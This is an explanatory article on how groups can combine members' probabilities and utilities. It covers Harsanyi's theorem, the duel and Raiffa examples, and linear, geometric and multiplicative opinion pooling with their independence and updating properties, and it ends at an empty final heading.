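# Pooling Beliefs and Pooling Values: Whether a Group, or an AI Acting for One, Should Combine Them Separately

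## What does it mean to combine a group's beliefs and values?

Families, company boards and governments have to settle on one course of action even when their members disagree. Members may disagree about the facts, such as whether a new road will cut traffic, or about what matters, such as how many felled trees a shorter journey is worth. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have studied how a group can turn such differences into a single choice since the 1950s. A group can first agree on one view of the facts and one scale of values, and then choose. Alternatively, each member can reach a verdict from their own beliefs and values, and the group can combine the verdicts. The two procedures can lead to opposite choices, even when every member reaches the same verdict.

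### Acts, states and expected utility

Suppose a village committee must decide where to hold its summer fair. Decision theorists call the weather on the day the *state*, meaning how the world turns out, which the committee can't control and doesn't yet know. The committee's options are *acts*. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*. The table lists the outcomes and, in brackets, how strongly one member, Ruth, values each.

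| Act | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Fair in the field | Washed-out fair (0) | Good fair (10) |
| Fair in the hall | Cramped fair (6) | Cramped fair (6) |

The numbers in brackets are Ruth's *utility function*. Her *credence* in rain is her degree of belief that it will rain, expressed as a probability. To find the *expected utility* of an act *a*, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence in the state that leads to it, and adds up the results:

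EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(a(s))

Here p(s) is her credence in state *s* and a(s) is the outcome of the act in that state. If Ruth's credence in rain is 0.3, the field's expected utility is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. The hall's is 6, so she prefers the field.

A colleague with Ruth's utilities but a credence of 0.5 in rain prefers the hall, because for him the field is worth only 5. Another colleague agrees with Ruth about the weather but minds a cramped fair less and gives it a utility of 8, so she prefers the hall too. A vote would not reveal that the first disagrees with Ruth about the chance of rain, while the second disagrees about how bad a cramped fair would be.

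In theory, we could separate a person's beliefs from their values given a long enough list of their choices. The standard model comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. As Mongin (2015) explains in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, if a person's preferences over acts obey Savage's axioms, those preferences determine the person's probabilities exactly. They also determine the person's utilities, except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

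### Harsanyi's theorem

The starting point for most later work is a theorem about groups whose members differ only in their values. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and that society does the same. He joined society's ranking to the individual rankings by a single condition, a version of the Pareto principle: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. It follows that society's utility for any outcome *x* is a weighted sum of the individual utilities (plus, at most, a constant that never affects a choice):

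U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

The indifference condition alone allows some weights to be zero or negative. A stronger condition makes them all positive. It requires society to rank one lottery above another whenever somebody does and nobody ranks it lower.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use the stronger condition and prove the result with little more than a coin. In a pared-down version of their argument, Mira would like some apples and Tom some strawberries, and society's utility is zero if both go without. Compare two lotteries on the toss of a fair coin:

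- **Together:** on heads Mira gets her apples and Tom his strawberries; on tails neither gets anything.
- **Apart:** on heads only Mira gets her fruit; on tails only Tom gets his.

Mira has an even chance of apples in both lotteries and Tom has an even chance of strawberries, so both people are indifferent between the lotteries, and society must be too. Society's expected utility for "together" is half the value of the two gifts combined. For "apart" it is half the value of the apples alone plus half the value of the strawberries alone. These must be equal, so the value of the two gifts combined is the sum of their separate values. When only Mira's share is at stake, society has to rank lotteries as she does, so the value it puts on her apples is her own utility for them multiplied by a fixed number, her weight.

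The formula's moral significance is disputed. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, recount two flaws that critics found in Harsanyi's argument. First, the weights may change when people's utilities change, which a classical utilitarian would not accept. Second, the utilities describe attitudes to risk and, as the economist Amartya Sen objected, need not measure how well off anyone is. The question of how to combine beliefs arises whether or not these objections are right.

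The proof depends on everyone believing that the coin is fair. If Tom suspects that it favours tails, he prefers "apart", since tails is the side that brings him strawberries. The group is then no longer unanimously indifferent, as the argument requires. Economists distinguish *risk*, where the probabilities are given, from *uncertainty*, where people can form only subjective assessments (Mongin and Pivato, *Social Preference and Social Welfare Under Risk and Uncertainty*). Harsanyi's theorem applies to risk, but most public disputes involve uncertainty. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, observe that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people hold very different views about how to achieve them.

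### Two ways to combine

Suppose now that each person *i* has a probability function pᵢ as well as a utility function uᵢ. Under *separate pooling* the group combines the probabilities into a single function P, combines the utilities by a weighted sum, and chooses the act with the highest value of

Σₛ P(s) · Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(a(s))

A *pooling rule* is a function that produces P from the individual probabilities. The simplest is a plain average. Separate pooling is also called two-stage aggregation, or *ex post* ("after the event") aggregation because the group values each outcome as it would stand once the state was known.

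Under *ex ante* ("before the event") *aggregation* the group combines preferences over acts that people have already formed with their own beliefs. In the simplest case it adds up their expected utilities:

Σᵢ wᵢ · Σₛ pᵢ(s)uᵢ(a(s))

The formulas differ only in whose probability multiplies each person's utility. If everyone has the same probabilities and the pooling rule leaves them unchanged, both formulas give the same number for every act, since the order of addition makes no difference. So nobody working in Harsanyi's setting has to choose between them. When beliefs differ, the formulas can give different numbers for the same act.

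Each route has a matching unanimity principle. The *ex ante Pareto principle* says that if everyone prefers one act to another, the group must prefer it too, whatever beliefs led them to agree. Ex ante aggregation with positive weights always satisfies this principle. The weaker *ex post Pareto principle* says only that if everyone would rather have outcome *x* for certain than outcome *y* for certain, the group must rank *x* above *y*. Such comparisons don't depend on beliefs, and separate pooling with positive weights always respects them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers and economists who have explored keeping the Pareto principle for certain outcomes while rejecting it for uncertain prospects.

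Separate pooling also requires more information than ex ante aggregation, because it needs a probability function and a utility function from everyone rather than just their preferences. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin imagines an insurer who consults a panel of experts before launching a new policy but doesn't know how to elicit their subjective probabilities. The insurer can only ask them to rank the possible versions of the policy and then combine the rankings.

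Someone who knows only a person's rankings cannot always infer that person's beliefs from them. Savage's method of recovering probabilities from preferences assumes that an outcome is worth the same to a person in every state. But money, for example, may be worth less to someone in a state in which he dies. Mongin points out that if the value of outcomes can vary freely with the state, preferences alone no longer determine the probabilities, because many different pairs of beliefs and values fit the same choices.

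### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues give the best-known example of the two routes pulling apart. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, and either can still back out. One will win and the other will die. Each man assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing. A man whose credence in his own victory is *p* expects

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

from the fight. This exceeds 0, the utility of staying at home, only if *p* is greater than 5/6, or about 83 percent. Suppose each man is 90 percent sure that he will win. Then each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, and both want to fight.

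Under ex ante aggregation, the group also prefers the duel. The average of the men's expected utilities is +0.4, against 0 for no duel, and the ex ante Pareto principle requires the group to prefer the duel because both men do. Under separate pooling, the group refuses the duel. The first man's credence that he will win is 0.9 and the second man's credence that the first will win is 0.1, so the group's credence is the average, 0.5. Whoever wins, one man has utility 1 and the other −5, an average of −2. The group therefore expects −2 from the duel and 0 from calling it off.

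Changing the weights in the averages would give the duel a positive expected utility only if the group heavily favored the same man in both utilities and probability of winning. If the group weights the two men's utilities equally, every possible result of the fight is worth −2, so the pooled probability has no effect. If the pooled probability is one half, the group's expected utility is −2 however it weights the men's utilities. Even if the group gives one man's utilities 90 percent of the weight and his victory a probability of 90 percent, its expected utility is −0.08.

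The ex post Pareto principle supports neither side here, because the men rank the three outcomes in opposite orders and so do not agree on how to rank any pair. They agree only on the act of duelling, and they could not both favor it if they held the same beliefs, because their chances of winning cannot both exceed 5/6. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that this sort of agreement gives the group no compelling reason to approve the duel, not that the group should forbid it.

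### Raiffa's panel of experts

An older, similar example appears in *Decision Analysis*, a 1968 textbook by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. A decision maker asks a panel of experts how likely various scenarios are and how desirable their outcomes would be. Raiffa noticed that every expert might prefer one option while their average probabilities and average utilities favoured the other. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* gives a version with two people, Alice and Bob, two acts, *x* and *y*, and two states.

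| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's credence | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Alice's utility for *x* | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Alice's utility for *y* | 1 | 6 | **5.0** |
| Bob's credence | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Bob's utility for *x* | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Bob's utility for *y* | 9 | 2 | **6.9** |
| Average credence | 0.45 | 0.55 | |
| Average utility for *x* | 6 | 6 | **6.0** |
| Average utility for *y* | 5 | 4 | 4.45 |

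Alice and Bob both prefer *y*. Alice wants *y* if state 2 holds, which she thinks it probably does, and Bob wants *y* if state 1 holds, which he thinks is the likely state. The averages favour *x*. As before, averaging the probabilities is not the cause, because *x* has the higher average utility in both states and would win under any pooled probability. Raiffa thought the decision maker should go by the averages. Mongin later proved that, dictatorship aside, the ex ante Pareto principle is essentially incompatible with differences in belief, so the clash is not peculiar to averaging.

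Gilboa and colleagues treat the panel and the duel as similar cases, but Metschl doubts that they are. Society may have its own opinion of duelling, whereas Raiffa's decision maker has, by assumption, no view apart from what the experts supply. He might therefore feel more bound by their unanimous advice than society is by two duellists' eagerness to fight. It is also somewhat odd to average the experts' *utilities*, because a client who hires a geologist usually wants to know what is under the ground and can decide for himself how much finding oil is worth to him.

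### Why beliefs might need different treatment

The case for separate pooling starts from a difference between believing and wanting. A belief can be wrong about the world. Two duellists may each be 90 percent sure of victory, but one will lose, and they cannot both have good grounds for their confidence. Evidence bears on beliefs, and when people share their evidence, their beliefs often become more alike. Harsanyi went further, holding that rational people with the same information would have the same beliefs. On that view, a difference in credence is a sign that somebody knows something the others don't, so a group has good reason to pool its information before acting.

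Values do not obviously work like this. Someone who prefers wine to beer has made no mistake, and two people who know all the same facts may still disagree about whether a benefit to the young justifies a given risk to the old. Philosophers have long disputed whether such judgements can be true or false. Moral realists think a person can be as wrong about cruelty as about the weather, while others think there are no moral facts to be wrong about. Even without settling that dispute, we can see why a group might owe its members' values a kind of respect that it does not owe their forecasts. Metschl describes a social planner who feels bound by people's aims and interests but free to set aside their judgements of fact.

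Metschl adds that the people concerned might still insist on their unanimous choice, even knowing that they reached it from opposed beliefs and values. Information is often missing when a decision is due, so disagreement about the facts persists, and no higher authority can tell the group who is right. Separate pooling then replaces the members' beliefs with a probability that may match none of theirs, such as the even chances that neither duellist thinks he has.

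The line between beliefs and values also depends on how fully the group describes its outcomes. Ruth gave the cramped fair a utility of 6. If she did so partly because she expects few people to come to the hall, her utility partly reflects a belief about attendance, and a committee that averages it with other members' utilities is pooling beliefs along with values. To keep the two separate, the committee would have to treat "cramped and full" and "cramped and empty" as different outcomes, and ask each member for a credence about attendance as well as about rain.

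## How do the main rules for pooling probabilities work?

Separate pooling needs a rule for turning the members' credences into one set of probabilities. Suppose two members of the village committee, Nora and Felix, put the chance of rain at 0.9 and 0.6. The committee could settle on a figure in between, or on one higher than both because two people have separately come to expect rain. Statisticians have developed rules that give each of these answers.

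### Three formulas

Write pᵢ(s) for person *i*'s credence in state *s*. In *linear pooling* each person gets a weight wᵢ, the weights add up to one, and the group takes the weighted average:

P(s) = w₁p₁(s) + … + wₙpₙ(s)

*Geometric pooling* also uses weights that add up to one, but as exponents:

P(s) = c · p₁(s)^w₁ · … · pₙ(s)^wₙ

The number c rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the states sum to one. For two people with equal weights, the group multiplies their credences in each state, takes the square root, and rescales. *Multiplicative pooling* in its simplest form leaves the weights out:

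P(s) = c · p₁(s) · … · pₙ(s)

The table applies the three rules to Nora and Felix, with equal weights where the rule has weights.

| | Rain | Dry | Pooled credence in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Felix | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Linear (average) | 0.75 | 0.25 | **0.75** |
| Geometric (square root of product) | 0.735 | 0.2 | 0.735 / 0.935 ≈ **0.79** |
| Multiplicative (product) | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ **0.93** |

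Odds make it clearer why only the last figure exceeds both inputs. Nora's odds on rain are 9 to 1 and Felix's are 1.5 to 1. Multiplicative pooling multiplies them, giving 13.5 to 1, or a probability of about 0.93. Felix's opinion raises Nora's odds by half, and any credence above 0.5 would raise them. If his credence were 0.4, Nora's odds would be multiplied by two thirds, and the group's probability would be about 0.86, below hers. Geometric pooling takes the square root of the product, about 3.7 to 1, which must lie between the two original odds. Multiplying makes sense if Felix's 0.6 is further evidence for rain, and averaging does if it is a rival estimate of the same chance.

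### Why linear pooling follows from treating each event on its own

There are infinitely many possible pooling rules, so theorists usually write down conditions that a good rule should meet and work out which rules meet them. The statistician Mervyn Stone wrote about linear pooling in 1961, and around 1980 János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, found conditions that single it out. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give a version with two conditions:

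- **Eventwise independence:** the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.
- **Unanimity preservation:** if all the members have the same probability function, the group adopts it.

If there are more than two states and the rule must work for every possible combination of opinions, only linear rules meet both conditions. The original theorems used a different unanimity condition, that the group gives an event zero probability whenever every member does.

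We can see why with three states: rain, snow and dry. Suppose every member gives snow zero probability. The group must do the same, because it would if the members agreed about everything, and by eventwise independence their opinions about rain don't affect the group's probability for snow. "Rain or snow" then has the same probability as "rain", both for each member and for the group, so the group must pool credences in both events with the same function. If every member instead gives rain zero probability, the same argument shows that the group uses this function for "snow" too.

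Call the function f, and suppose it could rain or snow, but not both. If x lists the members' credences in rain and y lists their credences in snow, then x + y lists their credences in "rain or snow". The group's probabilities must add in the same way, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The only functions that satisfy this equation and never produce a negative probability are weighted sums with no negative weights. The weights must sum to one, because the group is certain of an event when every member is.

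The argument fails when there are only two states. Geometric pooling gave Nora and Felix 0.79, which depends only on their credences in rain, and it also preserves unanimity.

The theorem also prevents a group from giving members more weight on the subjects they know best. Suppose Nora gives rain a probability of 0.6 and snow 0.1, while Felix gives rain 0.2 and snow 0.6. If the committee follows Nora on rain and Felix on snow, it gives each event a probability of 0.6. The total is 1.2, but the probabilities of two events that exclude each other can't add up to more than 1.

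Eventwise independence lets a committee take one question at a time, and nobody can shift its probability for snow by adding a question about hail. But the condition also covers artificial combinations such as "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates". It would be strange to pool people's credences in that combined event while ignoring what they think about blizzards and interest rates separately. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, therefore let the group leave such combinations off its list of questions. For some of these shorter lists, non-linear rules satisfy the same kinds of conditions.

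### Shared news and private news

The case for geometric pooling rests on how a group should learn. Suppose the whole committee hears a forecast that is twice as likely to come before a rainy day as before a dry one. By Bayes' theorem, everybody should double their odds on rain, so Nora moves to 18 to 1 and Felix to 3 to 1. The geometric mean of their odds is now about 7.3 to 1, exactly double its earlier value. The committee would have got the same answer by pooling first and then updating on the forecast. The requirement that pooling and updating on shared evidence give the same result in either order is called *external Bayesianity*. Multiplicative pooling violates it here because the product of the odds quadruples, which counts the forecast twice. Linear pooling generally violates it too.

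In *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) say that multiplicative pooling satisfies external Bayesianity, but they define the condition only for evidence that rules some states out completely. Such evidence does not change the relative probabilities of the remaining states, so counting it twice does no harm.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that geometric pooling is the only externally Bayesian rule under certain regularity conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, later described all externally Bayesian rules. These rules include geometric ones whose weights vary with the group's opinions. Dietrich and List regard the extra conditions that exclude such rules as technical and not especially compelling, so they think geometric pooling still lacks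 a fully convincing characterisation.

The forecast might instead reach only Felix. He could update before the committee pools, or the committee could pool first and then update when he shares the forecast. Dietrich and List call the requirement that both orders give the same probability *individualwise Bayesianity*, and they prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy it. If Felix updates first, his odds double from 1.5 to 3 and the product doubles from 13.5 to 27, which is also the result of pooling first. Under geometric pooling with equal weights, his update would raise the group's odds only by a factor of about 1.4.

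To prove the theorem, they start with members who each spread their credence evenly over the states. From there, Felix could arrive at any other credences by updating on suitable evidence. The condition then requires the group to update on the same evidence, which means multiplying its probabilities by Felix's. Repeating this for every member gives the product of all their credences, multiplied by whatever probabilities the group started with:

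P(s) = c · P₀(s) · p₁(s) · … · pₙ(s)

The extra term P₀, the *calibrating function*, drops out if it is the same for every state, leaving the simple formula used for Nora and Felix. Dietrich and List recommend the simple formula when people share no background information. If everyone starts from the same *prior*, meaning the probabilities they held before getting their private evidence, the simple formula counts that prior once for each person. The calibrating function must then divide out all but one of the copies.

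This correction can be large. Suppose Nora and Felix live somewhere wet and both started from a 0.8 chance of rain, or odds of 4 to 1. Felix's 0.6 now means he has seen evidence against rain. Dividing 13.5 by 4 gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, so the pooled credence is about 0.77 instead of 0.93.

### Choosing a rule by the evidence behind the opinions

Dietrich and List conclude that the right rule depends on what the group wants from its pooled probability and on what its members know. If the group wants to represent its members' opinions fairly, it has procedural grounds for linear pooling. If it wants to make the best use of their evidence, it should pool geometrically when they all have the same evidence and multiplicatively when each has private evidence. They imagine a panel of climate experts who each give an event a probability of 0.9. If the experts have all read the same data, the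 panel has no reason to depart from 0.9. But if each started from a much lower figure and moved to 0.9 because of separate evidence, the panel has more evidence than any one expert, so its probability should be higher than 0.9.

Real groups often fall between these cases. Some evidence may have reached three of five members, or two members may have read different newspapers that relied on the same forecast. Dietrich and List accept that neither geometric nor simple multiplicative pooling is right for partly shared evidence, and that multiplying goes wrong when private evidence is correlated.

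People with the same evidence can sometimes learn from each other. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss the philosopher David Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97 percent confident about a drug dosage and an equally qualified colleague who is 96 percent confident. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, but Christensen thinks she should become more confident. Even if both have seen the same notes, the colleague's answer is a useful check on her reasoning. Multiplicative pooling would raise her confidence to about 99.9 percent, which is too high if both doctors tend to make the same mistakes.

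Elkin and Pettigrew also give an accuracy argument for linear pooling. Suppose we penalise a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Nora expects 0.9 to be the most accurate figure the group could adopt. Felix would prefer 0.6, but he too expects 0.9 to be more accurate than 0.93. So if the group adopts 0.93, every member expects 0.9 to do better. Pettigrew proved that a group avoids this problem only if its probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and the result holds for a wide class of accuracy measures.

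The argument suits a group that wants a probability all its members can endorse. It is less persuasive if the members are pooling to learn from one another, because Nora judges 0.93 by the credence she had before hearing from Felix.

### Other people's credences as data

In principle, somebody who wants to learn from Nora and Felix doesn't need a pooling formula. A *supra-Bayesian* treats the two reports as evidence and updates on them with Bayes' theorem:

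P(s | reports) ∝ P(s) · P(reports | s)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling. Suppose the committee's chair initially thinks rain and dry are equally likely. She knows that Nora reports 0.9 before 45 percent of rainy days and 5 percent of dry days, so that report favours rain by 9 to 1. Felix reports 0.6 before 30 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry days, which favours rain by 1.5 to 1. If the reports are independent given the weather, the chair multiplies these ratios to get 13.5 to 1, or a probability of rain of about 0.93. But if Felix only looks at the forecast that Nora has already used, his report may add nothing to hers, in which case the chair should stay at 0.9.

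A supra-Bayesian may arrive at different formulas in different cases. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) derives a product formula for experts whose reports are independent given the truth, and a linear formula for a decision maker who specifies only the average reports she expects and requires her updating formula to meet a consistency condition.

The supra-Bayesian method needs a lot of information. The chair must have a probability for every combination of reports given each kind of weather. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find such a detailed model or agree on one, so simpler rules remain useful as substitutes.

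Taking the midpoint of two experts' credences is often a poor substitute. Suppose the chair would adopt Nora's credence if she heard only from Nora, and Felix's if she heard only from Felix, and plans to take the midpoint if she hears from both and they differ. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg recount a theorem by Philip Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera that these policies are jointly coherent only if she is certain that the two will agree. If she is considering finitely many possibilities, the same is true of any rule that always puts her credence strictly between theirs when they differ.

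Geometric pooling does better in one special case. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that it agrees exactly with the supra-Bayesian answer under these conditions:

- Everybody starts from the same prior, which gives every state some probability.
- Each person privately learns a true fact that may rule out some of the states, and everyone knows which facts each person might have learned.
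- Each person updates by Bayes' rule and reports a probability for every state, not just for one event of interest.

For example, suppose someone rolls a fair die, Nora learns that the number is even, and Felix learns that it is greater than three. Nora gives a probability of one third to each of 2, 4 and 6, and Felix gives one third to each of 4, 5 and 6. Geometric pooling gives zero to any number either of them has ruled out, which leaves 4 and 6 with a half each. Anyone who knew both facts would assign the same probabilities. Linear pooling gives one sixth each to 2 and 5, even though Felix knows the number isn't 2 and Nora knows it isn't 5.

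Baccelli and Stewart prove that the match holds for any weights that add up to one, as long as none of them is zero. The weights make no difference because people with a common prior still agree about the relative chances of the states that nobody has excluded. The pooled probabilities therefore depend only on that prior and on which states someone has excluded by giving them zero probability. Nobody can exclude the true state here, because people learn only truths. In other settings, one overconfident person can give the true state zero and prevent the whole group from considering it, which is why critics usually count these vetoes against geometric pooling.

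The evidence in this theorem is private, but the theorem doesn't conflict with Dietrich and List's advice to multiply, because the two cases differ in how much people's reports reveal. Nora's probabilities for the six numbers show exactly what she learned about the die, but Felix's credence of 0.6 in rain doesn't show what forecast he read, so the group has to infer the strength of his evidence from his credence.

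### The case for upco

Simple multiplicative pooling is also called *upco*, short for "updating on the credences of others". Pettigrew and Weisberg defend it with an example about a coin of unknown bias. Two friends start out treating every possible bias as equally likely. Each then tosses the coin 20 times in private, and one gets 5 heads while the other gets 15. If they average their opinions, the result has two peaks, one around each friend's estimate, and makes a fair coin look unlikely. If they multiply their opinions, they get exactly the opinion they would have reached by sharing their data, 20 heads in 40 tosses. The method works just as well when one friend has made more tosses than the other.

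Upco combines evidence perfectly in this way only if the opinions are about hypotheses that fix the chances of the data, such as the coin's bias, and the two sets of data are independent given each hypothesis. The other person's prior must also be uniform. If that prior isn't uniform but is known, dividing by it corrects the result. If it is unknown, upco has the same effect as multiplying the two priors and then updating on both sets of data. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this can also be reasonable when the other person's prior reflects insight or experience.

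In *Jeffrey Pooling* (2025), Pettigrew and Weisberg ask how someone should revise related beliefs after changing their mind about one question. Suppose a voter is 40 percent confident that a candidate will win and reads a columnist who says 80 percent. Splitting the difference gives 60 percent, and upco gives about 73 percent. The voter now also has to revise their credence that a second candidate from the same party will win. A standard method is *Jeffrey conditionalization*. The voter keeps the same credences about the second candidate supposing the first wins and supposing the first loses, then averages the two, weighting each by the new credence that the first candidate will win or lose, respectively.

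The voter then reads a second column, which gives the second candidate a 60 percent chance. The reading order shouldn't matter. Suppose the voter's original credences were 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only the first does, 0.2 that only the second does, and 0.4 that neither does. With upco, the voter ends up about 76 percent confident that the first candidate will win, in either order. With difference-splitting, the result is 60.3 percent in one order and 61.0 percent in the other.

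Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant, provided the rule also has these properties:

- If the other person's credence is one half, a higher starting credence leads to a higher result.
- Small changes in the credences never make the result jump.
- Two people whose credences are both one half stay there.
- Swapping the two people's credences makes no difference.

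The last property limits the result to people who are equally competent and well informed. Pettigrew and Weisberg do not claim that upco is always best, and they accept that order should sometimes matter. The argument is also weaker for a committee that collects everyone's credences at once than for a reader who consults one source after another.

### Dividing the states differently

Another problem with geometric and multiplicative pooling is that their results depend on how finely the group divides up the possibilities. Suppose two people's credences in two states are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Geometric pooling with equal weights gives the first state 0.50. If the second state is then split in two, the credences might become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Neither person has changed their mind about the first state, but the square roots of the products are now 0.4, about 0.265 and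 0.1, so the first state gets 0.4 / 0.765, or about 0.52. Multiplicative pooling raises it from 0.50 to 0.67, while linear pooling keeps it at 0.50.

The first state gains because the two people disagree about how to divide up the second. A geometric average shrinks when its inputs are far apart, so disagreement within the second state lowers that state's total. As a result, the group's probability can differ from one that both people share. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both give "no rain" a probability of one half but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the group pools over no rain, light rain and heavy rain, its probability of no rain rises slightly above one half.

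Dietrich and List avoid some of this arbitrariness by pooling over complete possible worlds, but a group still has to decide how much detail its worlds contain. Whoever drafts the list of scenarios for an expert panel could change the panel's conclusion by splitting one of them. The problem disappears under Baccelli and Stewart's conditions once the states are detailed enough to express what each person has learned. People who share a prior agree on how to divide probability among the possibilities that remain, so splitting a state further creates no new disagreement.

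### Keeping a set of probabilities

In *imprecise pooling*, a group adopts a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two versions. The *convex* version contains every weighted average of the members' opinions, so Nora and Felix's group would have every credence from 0.6 to 0.9. The *non-convex* version contains only the members' own opinions, here 0.6 and 0.9. Both versions satisfy eventwise independence, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity, once we adapt those conditions to sets, and neither lets one member determine the result. No rule that produces a single probability function can meet all these conditions for every combination of opinions. According to Elkin and Pettigrew, the non-convex version meets every condition in their survey, and the convex version meets all except the preservation of judgements that two events are independent.

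This success is less impressive than it sounds, because the non-convex version lists the members' opinions without combining them. It also gives the group no way to discount a bad opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that an extremist who knows the rule could submit a credence close to 0 or 1 and stretch the group's range to something like 0.01 to 0.99, leaving the group with almost no opinion.

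A set of probabilities may also fail to settle what to do. Suppose a committee with Ruth's utilities keeps both 0.3 and 0.5 as its credences in rain. The field has the higher expected utility at 0.3, but the hall does at 0.5, so the committee needs a further rule to decide between them. One such rule is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. Here that is the hall, whose lowest expected utility is 6, compared with 5 for the field.

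## Can a pooled probability preserve independence and Bayesian updating?

Suppose it might rain at next year's fair, and the old boiler in the hall might break down. Nora gives each event a credence of 0.8 and Felix gives each 0.2. Both think the weather has nothing to do with the boiler, so they treat the events as *independent*, meaning that learning that one has happened would not change their credence in the other. Each person's credence that both will happen is therefore the product of their credences in the two events. The table shows their credences in the four possible combinations and the results of pooling them with equal weights.

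| | Rain and breakdown | Rain only | Breakdown only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Felix | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Linear pool | **0.34** | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Geometric pool | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The linear pool gives each event a probability of 0.5 and both together a probability of 0.34, whereas independence would require 0.25. The committee now thinks that rain would raise the chance of a breakdown from 0.5 to 0.68, although Nora and Felix both think rain makes no difference to it. This can change a decision, for example if the committee would lose £100 if it could use neither the field nor the hall, and could avoid the loss by reserving the school gym for £30. The reservation is worth buying at a probability of 0.34, where the expected loss is £34, but not at 0.25, where it is £25.

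When two people with weights w and 1 − w both treat X and Y as independent, the pooled probability of both events exceeds the product of the pooled probabilities by

w(1 − w) · (p₁(X) − p₂(X)) · (p₁(Y) − p₂(Y))

For Nora and Felix this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. It is zero only if one person has all the weight or the two people agree about at least one of the events. A negative result means that, under the pooled probabilities, learning that one event happened makes the other less likely.

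Geometric pooling preserves independence here. Each person's credence in a combination is a number for the weather times a number for the boiler, and the pooled credence has the same form after the group multiplies credences and takes roots. But independence can be lost when the group divides an outcome into more specific ones. If both things go wrong, the committee might cancel the fair or postpone it. Suppose Nora splits her 0.64 into 0.32 for each, while Felix splits his 0.04 into 0.03 and 0.01. Neither has changed their mind about rain or the boiler, but geometric pooling now gives a probability of about 0.244 that both go wrong, while the product of the two separate pooled probabilities is about 0.246. Simple multiplicative pooling gives 0.143 and 0.184.

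### What the theorems rule out

Robert Laddaga raised the problem in 1977 as an objection to the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who had proposed that groups reach a consensus by weighted averaging. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, replied with a theorem about pooling rules in general. They assume that there are at least three states and that the rule must work for every combination of opinions. Pooling each state on its own, and giving zero probability to any state that every member gives zero, already forces the group to use linear pooling. Lehrer and Wagner add the condition that if every member treats two events as independent, the group must do so too. Only dictatorial rules, which always adopt the same person's probabilities, meet all these conditions. To show that one person must then have all the weight, Lehrer and Wagner imagine that a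 member with weight w gives the first three states probabilities of 0, ½ and ½, while everyone else gives them ½, ½ and 0. Every member is certain of either "state 1 or 2" or "state 2 or 3", and a certain event is independent of any other. The pool treats the two events as independent only if

(1 − w/2) · (½ + w/2) = ½

which is true only when w is 0 or 1. Since somebody must have a positive weight, that person has all of it. Certainty is an unusual source of independence, so Lehrer and Wagner give a second example, with four or more states, in which nobody is certain of anything.

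This theorem doesn't cover geometric pooling, because the rescaling makes the group's probability for one state depend on opinions about the others. But Christian Genest and Carl Wagner published a theorem in 1987 that does. Dietrich and List report that it covers a much wider class of rules, including all the non-dictatorial linear, geometric and multiplicative ones. It requires at least five states. With four or fewer, some non-dictatorial rules can meet the same conditions. This fits the example, where geometric pooling kept rain and the boiler independent over four combinations but not after the committee added a fifth.

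Geometric pooling does preserve a narrower kind of independence. Suppose the committee asks about rain, attendance and takings, and every member thinks that rain affects takings only by keeping people away, so once they know the attendance, they consider the weather irrelevant to the takings. This is an example of *Markov independence*, in which knowing the answers to a few questions makes all the others irrelevant to a given question. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) proves that geometric pooling preserves it, so if the members agree on a network of such direct connections, the group's probabilities fit the same network. The guarantee doesn't extend to diagrams in which separate causes share an effect. Rain and a breakdown jointly affect whether the committee cancels the fair, and adding cancellation to the list of states was enough to correlate rain with a breakdown.

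### Is independence worth preserving?

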